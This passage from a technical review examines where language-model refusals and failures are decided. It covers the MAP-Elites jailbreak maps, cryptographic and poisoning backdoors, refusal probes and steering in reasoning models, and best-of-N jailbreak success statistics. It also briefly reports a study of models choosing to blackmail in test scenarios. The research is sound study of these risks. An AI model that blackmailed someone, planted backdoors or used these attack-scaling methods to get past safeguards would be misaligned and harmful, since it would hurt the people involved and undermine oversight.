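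They also found that the edge of a flat region is closer in some directions than in others. They compared meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of two such directions, and described the edge with an exponent p. If two directions are equally sensitive, the angles for an even mixture and for either direction alone satisfy

sin(mixture angle) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin(single-direction angle)

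An exponent of 2 means that mixtures are no different from the original directions. Random directions gave values near 2, while meaningful directions averaged about 2.3, so a mixture had to go about 5% further to have the same effect. This is evidence that model states are more resistant to mixtures than to meaningful changes, but the effect is small. Differences between single directions were much larger. On one measure of the output, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least, so a map made with a few random directions could easily miss the most sensitive one.

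Finlayson and colleagues give another reason not to rely on random changes. They found barriers between basins on paths between internal states from real text, but mostly not on paths between artificial states with similar statistics. Barrier height alone separated real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The borders seem to lie between states that the model uses, so a map should follow paths between real prompts.

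These results appear to conflict with Liu and Chu's conclusion that language models do not group similar prompts together. Some of the conflict may come from how Liu and Chu measured distance when they compared language models with an image classifier. They scaled the classifier's internal vectors to the same length first, but used raw differences for the language models. Finlayson and colleagues note that the internal state vectors for real text generally grow longer from layer to layer, so the raw distance between two states can increase even if the angle between them stays the same.

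### Neurons that gradients miss

Gradients can also miss the parts of a model that control its behavior. Liu, who found the dose thresholds for arithmetic and language, compared two ways of finding four neurons already known to control a behavior. With the same amount of computation, ranking neurons by gradient found none of the four, while screening them with contrasting prompts found all four.

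An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the log-odds of a behavior start at −4, a probability of 1.8%. Neuron A adds an amount equal to the dose. Neuron B adds

12/(1 + exp(−40(g − 0.3)))

where g is the dose. At a dose of zero, A's slope is 1 and B's is 0.003, so a gradient ranking puts A far ahead. At a dose of 0.5, A has raised the probability only to 2.9%, while B has raised it to 99.97%.

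Liu's explanation for real models is that the controlling neurons write in directions that barely affect the model's immediate output. A tiny push therefore has almost no effect, but a larger one moves the state far enough for later layers to amplify the change. The gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny pushes but misses this amplification, which requires a finite push.

Four neurons are a small sample, and the comparison may favor the contrast screen because Liu used the same kind of screen to find the controlling neurons, except those taken from earlier papers. The failure of the gradient ranking does not depend on that possible bias, and it agrees with the calculation for the logistic curve.

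### Maps of prompts

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps the prompts themselves, placing each on two axes from 0 to 1. The first axis measures how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario. The second measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. A language model assigned both scores.

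They divided the resulting square into 25 × 25 cells and searched it with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best example in every cell instead of a single best example. The search starts with 100 prompts. In each of 15,000 rounds, it alters a stored prompt, gets the tested model's response, and finds the cell where the new prompt belongs. The new prompt replaces the one stored there only if its response scores higher for harm.

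The score, called *Alignment Deviation*, ranges from 0 to 1. Two judge models rate ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating is the score.

| Model | Cells filled, of 625 | Filled cells above 0.5 | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The scores on Llama-3-8B's map are high almost everywhere, except in narrow bands where the authority score is about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. GPT-OSS-20B has separate patches of high scores, mainly for direct requests that claim little or moderate authority and for prompts that claim the most authority. GPT-5-Mini's map is nearly flat. Munshi and colleagues interpret the bands as a sign that the models recognize authority at discrete thresholds.

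Each cell keeps only its highest score, so the maps do not show how a typical prompt would score. The search averaged 24 attempts per cell. If every attempt had a 5% chance of producing a harmful response, 24 attempts would produce at least one 71% of the time. A model that usually refuses could therefore still have a mostly red map.

The maps also depend on the search algorithm. On GPT-OSS-20B, a different attack algorithm with the same number of queries filled 395 cells, and 18% of them scored above 0.5, compared with 64% for MAP-Elites.

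Munshi and colleagues did not repeat the maps on a finer grid or judge the same prompts repeatedly, so it is unknown whether the bands would survive. The bands could instead be an artifact of the grid, whose rows are each 0.04 wide. If the scoring model tends to give authority scores in multiples of 0.05, almost no prompts will land in the rows that start at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. Three of these four rows are close to the bands in Llama-3-8B's map. Scores rounded this way on both axes could fill at most 441 cells, and the fullest of the three maps has 452 filled cells. This evidence is circumstantial, but anyone with the data could test the explanation by counting the prompts in each row or shifting the grid lines.

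The ceiling at 0.50 may also come from the scoring. The settings give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and to their average probability of harm. If the score is the sum of these two halves, a response that both judges vote safe cannot score above 0.50. All four search methods run on GPT-5-Mini peaked at exactly 0.50. Under this scoring, the judges would still have found no harmful responses, but the average of 0.47 would not indicate moderately harmful ones. The score would also jump whenever a judge changed its vote.

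Repeated runs on five other models, with fewer queries, give a rough idea of the noise. The number of cells above 0.5 was stable for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95, with a standard deviation of 1.7) but varied widely for Llama 4 Maverick (128, with a standard deviation of 84).

A better test of a band would change only the claim of authority, in small steps, and average the scores of many sampled responses at each step. If the band remained, finer steps could show whether its edges are steep or gradual.

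Munshi and colleagues call the regions above 0.5 "behavioral attraction basins", but "failure regions" would be more accurate. In dynamical systems theory, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same attractor. The maps show no such movement because the experiment ends after a single response to each prompt. The term would fit if many different prompts led a conversation to the same lasting behavior, and the conversation returned to that behavior after a disturbance.

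They also argue that no continuous defense, such as a filter or paraphraser that changes similar prompts in similar ways, can remove these regions without also changing safe prompts. They derive a lower limit on the harm score that remains after such a defense and report that none of three defenses violated it. However, this limit is extremely weak by their own estimates. Even the tightest of the three limits falls below zero for any prompt more than about 0.006 from the nearest safe one, and because scores cannot be negative, no result beyond that distance could have violated it. The defenses' results varied widely. After one defense rewrote prompts according to written principles, only 27% of the failing cells still failed, although the search also filled far fewer cells.

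### Susceptibility to training data

Another kind of sensitivity map shows how much one component of a model changes in response to a small shift in the training data. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this *susceptibility*, a term borrowed from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field.

Suppose that a fraction h of the usual data is replaced with data of another kind, such as legal text. Baker and colleagues treat the weights as random, with values near the trained ones that give a low loss being the most likely. The susceptibility is

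χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of a quantity φ that measures the component's effect on the loss, n is the number of data samples, and β controls how tightly the weights stay near low-loss values. They prove that this equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the usual data. The second formula means that nobody has to retrain the model. It is enough to draw many sets of weights near the trained ones and see whether φ and ΔL rise and fall together.

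In a 3-million-parameter model, susceptibilities picked out the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as sentence starters and exponents in formulas, in a 14-million-parameter model. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun worked at a similar scale but measured related quantities instead of susceptibilities. They followed 144 components of Pythia-1B through 154 training checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. For each one, they measured how much the model's predictions changed when they slightly altered the component's weights and when they switched the component off.

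Changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next had a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, because comparing each component's sensitivity with the median effect of switching components off still gave a correlation of 0.50. Total sensitivity is therefore better for following the model's overall development than for finding the component responsible for a behavior.

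They also estimated how many directions in each component's weights the predictions constrain at the end of training. On the artificial task, ranking the components by this estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard method for sampling nearby weights moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Susceptibility estimates use the same family of sampling methods, so it is worth checking that their samples stay close enough to the trained model to describe it.

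Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that this research has not tested whether a model would respond the same way if training continued. Truong tested this in a small model learning modular addition, using a different disturbance: a brief increase in weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. After 500 steps, the response varied little across repeats compared with how much it differed between checkpoints. Internal measurements helped predict the response within a training run but did not reliably identify checkpoints from other runs that would respond alike, which suggests that a map from one run may not transfer to another.

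*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score responses during training, and to shifts in the preference data they learn from. This setting is closer to refusal, but the method still measures sensitivity to data rather than to a prompt. If a component had a high susceptibility to examples of refusal, that would suggest that training on more of them would change the component, but it would not show that any particular request is near the refusal boundary.

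*SPARK* (2026) uses "susceptibility" in another sense, to mean the average change in the internal state after adding small random noise to the input. This measures sensitivity to the input averaged over directions, so a single sensitive direction among thousands contributes little. *SPARK* treats the result as a measure of how strongly the model responds, not as a predictor of whether its answer is correct.

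### Switch points that no search can find

Even an excellent map covers only the inputs that someone can construct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can exploit this limitation to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden switch that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger.

One construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier gives the output the attacker wants when an input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original. Someone who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do this, so a search would find no sign of the switch however fine its grid.

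A second construction, for certain algorithms that learn from random features, hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the weights and training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Both results rule out a search method that always works, but they concern deliberate attacks on classifiers and do not imply that ordinary switch points in a chatbot are equally well hidden.

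Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger rule also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a certain number of labeled examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number can run the same training and learn it too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install this way. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

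However, the defender needs examples already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, so it does not help a researcher who has never seen the trigger or does not know whether a backdoor exists.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a behavior will occur without locating every input that causes it. For each query in a sample, they estimate the probability that the model's response will show the unwanted behavior. The largest probability grows predictably as the sample gets bigger, so they extend the trend to more queries than they tested. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries, on behaviors that included help with dangerous chemistry.

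Suppose the highest probability among 1,000 queries is one in a million, and its negative logarithm shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in queries. The highest probability among a million queries would then be about 0.9%. Testing each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have revealed nothing.

Such a forecast can warn that some queries will probably come close to a switch point, but it does not identify which ones. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker with the key to a signature backdoor would break this assumption with a single query, because ordinary queries never contain a valid signature, so sampling them reveals nothing about how the model responds to one.

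## Locating the decision within a single response

*Prefix resampling* can locate the point in a response where the outcome becomes fixed, which sampling whole responses cannot do. A researcher takes one finished response, keeps only its first sentence, and has the model write the rest many times. The refusal rate is the share of these continuations that are refusals. The researcher then repeats this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on, and plots the refusal rate against the number of sentences kept. Cutting after every token instead gives a finer curve but takes more compute.

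The method estimates the probability of an outcome given the prompt and the text so far. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) calls this probability recoverability when the outcome is a correct answer.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model refuses a request 80% of the time but answers it in one sampled response. In the third sentence of that response, the model guesses that the user is writing a novel, and the refusal rate among continuations from that point drops to 20%.

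| Text kept | True refusal rate | Refusals in 10 completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 8 |
| Sentence 1 | 80% | 7 |
| Sentences 1–2 | 80% | 9 |
| Sentences 1–3 | 20% | 2 |
| Sentences 1–4 | 20% | 3 |

With 10 completions per cut, the standard error is about 13 points at either rate, and about 18 points for the difference between two cuts. A true change of 60 points is more than three times as large, so it will usually be detectable. Smaller changes are hard to tell from chance. If the true rate stayed at 50% for 20 sentences, about five of the 20 steps between neighboring cuts would show a change of 30 points or more.

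The true refusal rate at a cut is the average of the rates after every sentence the model might write next, weighted by how likely each sentence is. This limits what the curve can look like. In the example, the third sentence can lower the rate from 80% to 20% at most a quarter of the time, and it can do so that often only if every other possible third sentence raises the rate to 100%.

A finished response also either refuses or does not, so every curve of refusal probability ends at 0% or 100%. Every response to a prompt with an uncertain outcome therefore contains a decision in this sense, so finding one is not evidence of a bifurcation. Decisions differ in how many steps they take. If a model refuses half the time, the squared changes in refusal probability along a response add up to 0.25 on average, which could be one change of 50 percentage points or 25 changes of 10.

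### Sudden and gradual decisions

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses from every token and also tried the likely alternatives to each token. In one response to a trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, where the distribution collapsed to a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

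The test for abrupt changes fitted straight lines to segments of each curve and compared a model with no breaks to one with at least one break. Several line segments also fit a smooth S-shaped curve better than a single line does, so support for a break does not always indicate a jump.

Resampling can also understate a sentence's importance if the model writes nearly the same sentence again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore compares the original only with replacements that differ in meaning. In its reasoning problems, sentences in which the model planned or backtracked had more influence than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations.

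*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found that some decisions build up gradually. The researchers chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it, and put longer and longer openings of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. They sampled 100 responses for each opening. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose over many sentences, with no spike at any single sentence.

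They also compared ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the decision. Sentences with the same kind of content that the model produced during resampling had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A location found by inserting outside text may therefore differ from the place where the model's own text determines the decision.

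### Where reasoning models refuse

In models that answer directly, a refusal is usually recognizable after a few tokens, as Howard and colleagues note. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, and the outcome could become fixed at any point in it.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied four open models. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and then five responses from each chain. An automated grader scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Fixing the chain of thought roughly halved the average standard deviation of the scores in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs). In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain by the end of the reasoning.

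They then applied prefix resampling to prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. The standard deviation of the scores had to be at least 0.43 across all responses to a prompt, but had to average no more than 0.03 among responses to the same chain. With five chains and all-or-nothing scores, only a two-to-three split meets the first requirement. They drew 32 such prompts for each of two models and generated 10 completions per cut.

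In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the standard deviation fell sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually. The prompts were selected so that the reasoning would settle the outcome, so these results show where in the reasoning that happens but not how common such prompts are.

The evidence for sudden decisions is stronger than the evidence for gradual ones. The average over 32 prompts can hide sudden decisions that come at different points. Yamaguchi and colleagues also show gradual changes in individual responses from GPT-OSS-20B, but only for three prompts and with just 10 completions, which leaves a large sampling error. The standard deviation is a poor measure of early changes because it falls only from 0.5 to 0.4 when the refusal rate moves from 50% to 80%.

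The sudden decisions are easier to see in the opening sentences. On a request for help with identity theft, the distilled Llama model refused in all 15 completions when its reasoning began by saying that "someone is asking me" how to do it. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. Other openings gave mixed results, so the first sentence does not always determine whether the model complies. The 15 refusals are also compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 18% for that opening.

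The same openings had broadly similar effects in a distilled Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the pattern from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself. The reason for the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is also unclear, because that model differs in both size and training.

A refusal depends only partly on the written reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering reversed 39% of the distilled Llama model's refusals when they kept the reasoning fixed, but 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering.

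### Internal scores that fall at opposite ends of the reasoning

Two studies of the same distilled models found a collapse in an internal measure of refusal, one at the end of the reasoning and the other at its start.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that converts a model's internal state at one token into a refusal score between 0 and 1. The training examples were harmful prompts that a model had refused and harmless prompts that it had answered. The probe correctly classified more than 95% of the validation examples. When poorly aligned models reasoned about harmful requests, the score rose, stayed high, and then fell abruptly at the tokens that close the reasoning. The paper calls this the *refusal cliff*. Well-aligned models showed little or no fall.

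A high probe score may partly reflect that the request is harmful, not just how likely the model is to refuse, because harmful content and refusal always occurred together in the training examples. The probe also learned only from states at the final token, so its scores at earlier tokens may not be comparable.

Yin and colleagues ran two kinds of causal test. In the first, they cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, which made the fall smaller and refusals more common. In the second, they switched off the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that lowered the score most. Removing about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%. These results are good evidence that both the reasoning and the heads affect refusal. But the formula for switching off a head applies to every token, so the test does not isolate the heads' effect at the closing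 tokens. Yin and colleagues also warn that removing heads can damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for the loss.

The size of the fall may also help in choosing training data. Fine-tuning the distilled Llama model on the 700 examples with the largest falls, out of about 40,000, reduced its harmful responses on one benchmark from 32% to 5%. The smallest comparison set had 5,600 examples, so it is unclear how well 700 random examples would have worked.

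*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning models, scoring how strongly each model's internal state pointed along refusal directions taken from the non-reasoning model. On harmful prompts, the two models' scores were similar while they processed the prompt, but at the first generated token the reasoning model's score dropped while the other model's stayed high. Relative to the average size of the scores, the gap widened by 189% for the distilled Llama model, 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only 20% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

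This drop does not reliably separate refusals from compliance. The reasoning models began nearly all their responses to harmful prompts with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in refusal. The distilled Llama model's score also fell on harmless prompts.

Interventions at the start nevertheless had large effects. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Safety" reduced harmful responses from 49% to 20% in the smaller Qwen model and from 37% to 4% in the Llama model. Adding the refusal directions to the internal state at only the first token reduced them to 15% and 7%, respectively. This is strong evidence that the opening can redirect the rest of the response. But because the models rarely begin this way on their own, it does not show that their usual first token decides the outcome.

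A learned vector worked much better at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning, than at the beginning. In the Llama model, harmful responses fell from 37% to 2% with the vector at the end but rose to 42% with it at the beginning. The learned vector more than doubled unnecessary refusals in both models. *First Token Matters* does not test the same interventions later in the reasoning, which would show whether they work better at the start.

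The two collapses can both be real because neither score is the probability of refusal. That probability cannot fall from one token to the next when averaged over what the model might write next, whereas both scores fall in typical runs. The closing tokens are a particularly clear case, because once the model has begun to write them, the rest are almost certain to follow and adding them barely changes the probability of refusal. Most of the fall at the cliff therefore reflects a change in the internal state after the outcome was largely settled. This is compatible with the early decisions found by prefix resampling in the same Llama model.

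### Critical windows

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, give a general account of how a response's outcome becomes fixed as the text is generated. They treat a model's possible responses as a mixture of groups, such as refusals and answers. Each new token changes how likely each group is. A *critical window* is the stretch of text over which the mixture narrows from a larger group to a smaller one within it.

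Suppose that refusals and answers are equally likely at first, and that 95% of refusals but only 1% of answers begin with "I'm sorry". After those words, the probability of refusal is 95/96, or about 99%. If each token were instead twice as likely in a refusal as in an answer, the odds of refusal would double with each token, and it would take seven tokens for the probability to pass 99%.

Their main theorem concerns cutting a response and resampling the rest. Let the small group be refusals that cite the law, and the larger group all refusals. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For a chosen error ε, the theorem has two conditions at the cut:

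- The openings of law-citing refusals and of all refusals are at most ε apart.
- The openings of refusals and of all other responses are at least 1 − ε² apart.

If both hold, and one cuts law-citing refusals at that point and resamples, the distance between the new responses and the model's refusals in general is at most

ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the probability of responses outside the larger group divided by the probability of those inside it. A cut just after "I'm sorry" could meet both conditions, since those words reveal that the response is a refusal but not which reason will follow. With ε = 0.1 and refusals half of all responses, the bound is 0.17. If only a tenth of responses are refusals, W is 9 and the bound rises to 0.74, which is too loose to be of much use.

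The theorem makes no assumptions about the form of the text distributions, but there may be no cut that meets both conditions. It also doesn't imply that critical windows are short. Li and colleagues assume in their jailbreak example that harmful and safe responses are indistinguishable up to some token and almost never overlap k tokens later, so the window is k tokens long by assumption. They also model problem solving as a random walk in which strong and weak solvers differ slightly in their chance of a step forward. Halving that difference makes the window about four times as long. The theory therefore covers both sudden and gradual decisions, and neither kind requires a stable state to disappear.

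One test of the theory used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five fill-in-the-blank questions, each with two options, such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the original answers again jumped exactly where the text first revealed each choice. This confirms the prediction, but the questions were designed to make the windows easy to find.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues ran three models on seven reasoning benchmarks, with 400 questions from each benchmark and 100 new completions per cut. They counted a critical window when the probability of reaching the same answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, windows appeared in 42% of responses from Llama, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5. With 100 completions per cut, such large jumps are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the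 cuts were at fixed fractions of each response, so neighboring cuts can be many tokens apart, and finer cuts might show that some of the jumps are gradual rises.

Responses with critical windows were also less accurate, by 36 to 46 percentage points on MATH. Some of this gap follows from the definition. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the probability of that answer cannot rise by 50 points unless it first falls. The probability of a rare wrong answer starts near zero and must reach 100% by the end of a response that gives it. Responses with wrong answers would therefore contain more windows even if mistakes were no more sudden than correct steps.

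### Swapping internal states between true and false answers

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for lasting states behind correct and false answers. He sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and classified the completions by searching for key phrases. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false.

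He calls these prompts "bifurcating", but this means only that their outcomes were mixed. He did not vary a control parameter or test whether any state gained or lost stability. A prompt that produces correct answers 90% of the time and false ones 10% would meet the definition in about 61% of such samples.

Akarlar also reports that correct and false runs diverge abruptly at the first generated token. The runs share a prompt, so they have to be identical before that token. Once the sampled tokens differ, the next-token probabilities will usually differ too, whether or not the final answer is settled. Prefix resampling after the first token would show how much of the decision that token accounts for.

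The causal test swapped internal states between runs of the same prompt. Replacing one layer's state in a correct run with the state from a false run produced a false answer in up to 87.5% of trials. The reverse swap produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar interprets the asymmetry as evidence that false answers form an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

A simpler explanation is that false answers are the default on these prompts. Without any swap, new samples were correct only 10.4% of the time, so disturbing a correct run could produce a false answer just because the model samples its answer again. The reported controls all concern attempts to correct false runs. The missing control would put the state from one correct run into another correct run of the same prompt and count how often the answer becomes false.

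The results are also noisy, with 24 trials per condition and the best of 28 layers reported for each direction. The correction test at layer 20 and the first token appears in three sweeps, with success rates of 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. The claim that correction requires sustained intervention is based on one of those sweeps, in which success rose from 12.5% (three trials) with one swapped token to 33.3% (eight trials) with four. Swapping states from matching prompts may have some corrective effect, but the evidence for an attractor is weak.

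### What could have been foreseen

Studies that use prefix resampling to locate decisions provide the best evidence on where outcomes become fixed. The swaps and forced openings show where an intervention can change an outcome, which may be at a different point. Foreseeing a decision requires an earlier measurement that predicts outcomes in new cases.

Under the averaging rule, the refusal rate after the next sentence equals, on average, the current rate. The model's internal state is computed from the same text, so a probe of that state cannot predict the direction of the next change better than the exact current rate does. A probe could still estimate the current rate with less compute than resampling, or predict that a large change is likely without predicting its direction.

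Akarlar reports the clearest forecast made before the model generates any text. A probe of the internal state at the end of the prompt predicted the rate of false answers on held-out prompts with a correlation of 0.78. The probe seems mainly to have detected the type of question, since the correlations within the three largest question categories were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none statistically significant.

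For refusal, the opening sentences tested by Yamaguchi and colleagues come closest to an early warning. In some cases they made the outcome predictable long before the response began, and the pattern partly carried over to a second model. But the sentences came from prompts already known to have mixed outcomes, and nobody used them to forecast refusals on new prompts. Yin and colleagues' probe did predict refusals on new prompts, but it used the last token before the response, which leaves almost no time for a warning.

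None of these studies tested whether a signal within a response can predict a large change. A suitable experiment would measure the refusal rate after every sentence of many responses and train a probe to predict the size of the next change. The probe would have to beat a prediction based on the current rate alone, since a rate near 50% leaves much more room for large changes in both directions than one near 0% or 100%.

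## Jailbreak success over repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can send the request again. Researchers measure how often repeated attempts succeed using the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one of N attempts gets a response that a judge labels harmful. This rate rises with N, sometimes steeply, which can look as if the model's defenses fail after a certain number of attempts.

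### The same probability at every attempt

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 0.01, where the chance is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90. If N is on a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped. It passes 10% at about 10 attempts and 90% at about 229, and seems to have a threshold in between. But the model has the same 1% chance of complying at every attempt. (Adding examples to a single prompt is different, because it changes the input and therefore p itself.)

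Averaging over prompts can also create features that look like changes in the model. The table shows two prompts, with p = 0.1 and p = 0.001.

| Attempts on each prompt | Success at p = 0.1 | Success at p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

The average barely rises between 50 and 100 attempts and then climbs again. A researcher could read this as a model that resists jailbreaks for a while and then becomes easier to jailbreak, although the model itself does not change.

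The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as N grows. Suppose one attack has p = 0.2 on half of the prompts and never works on the rest, while another has p = 0.05 on all of them. After one attempt, the first attack's success rate is 10% and the second's is 5%, but after 15 attempts the rates are 48% and 54%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, also at 15 attempts.

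### How a spread of probabilities makes a power law

For a single prompt, the probability that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with N. The average over many prompts can shrink much more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

which is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. This is close to a *power law*, in which multiplying N by ten always divides the failure rate by the same factor.

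The prompts that still fail after N attempts are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N, so the failure rate depends on how many such prompts there are. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that the average failure rate falls like N^(−b) if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. In data on 159 harmful prompts, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially for individual prompts, while the average across prompts followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with an average failure rate that fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so the data contained no tail of very resistant prompts.

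Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its exponent α from n attempts per prompt. The forecast is then

failure rate at N = failure rate at n × (n/N)^α

If 40% of prompts have resisted 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should resist 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which inserts each prompt's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, was off by 12 points on average. It treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed.

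*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a saturating exponential, rather than a power law, for jailbreak success as a function of the attacker's compute. Prompts that all had the same p would produce that shape if each attempt used the same amount of compute.

### A trap model with five numbers

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed power law. He adapts a *trap model*, which physicists use for particles in glass that escape from traps of random depth when heat gives them enough energy. The attacker makes N random variants of a prompt and samples M responses to each at temperature T. The probability that one response is unsafe is

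p = exp(−α − η/T)

where α is a barrier that belongs to the prompt and η is an extra barrier that differs from variant to variant. (This α is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' exponent. If the formula gives more than 1, p is set to 1.) For each prompt, η follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. Across prompts, α and log β each follow a bell curve. The five numbers are the means and spreads of these two curves and the correlation between α and log β.

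**Variants.** Averaging p over a prompt's variants gives

average p = e^(−α) × βT/(1 + βT)

Biroli calls the negative logarithm of this average the *effective barrier*, E. Across prompts, E is approximately normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, μ is 4.40 and σ is 1.76, so a typical prompt has a 1.2% chance of success per attempt, and a prompt one standard deviation harder has a 0.2% chance.

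Responses to the same variant share the barrier η, so they are less useful than responses to separate variants. Suppose half of a prompt's variants have p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0. Sampling one random variant 20 times succeeds 49% of the time, while sampling 20 random variants once each succeeds 88% of the time. In the trap model, this difference is small when M is well below e^α, and success then depends almost entirely on the product NM.

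**Temperature.** The formula divides only the variant's barrier by the temperature T. With α = 2 and η = 1, p is 1.8% at T = 0.5, 5.0% at T = 1 and 6.9% at T = 1.5. Biroli fitted the model at T = 1 and predicted success at four other temperatures for 100 prompts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than when he divided both barriers by T. This is good evidence for one small model between T = 0.5 and T = 1.5. However, in *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found no systematic effect of temperature with ten prompts and different attacks. The formula also cannot hold down to T = 0, where each variant either always succeeds or always fails, apart from rounding, but the formula predicts that nearly all of them fail.

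### One family of curves and a changing exponent

If E is normally distributed, the failure rate depends on only two quantities: the spread σ and the rescaled number of attempts

z = NM × e^(−μ)

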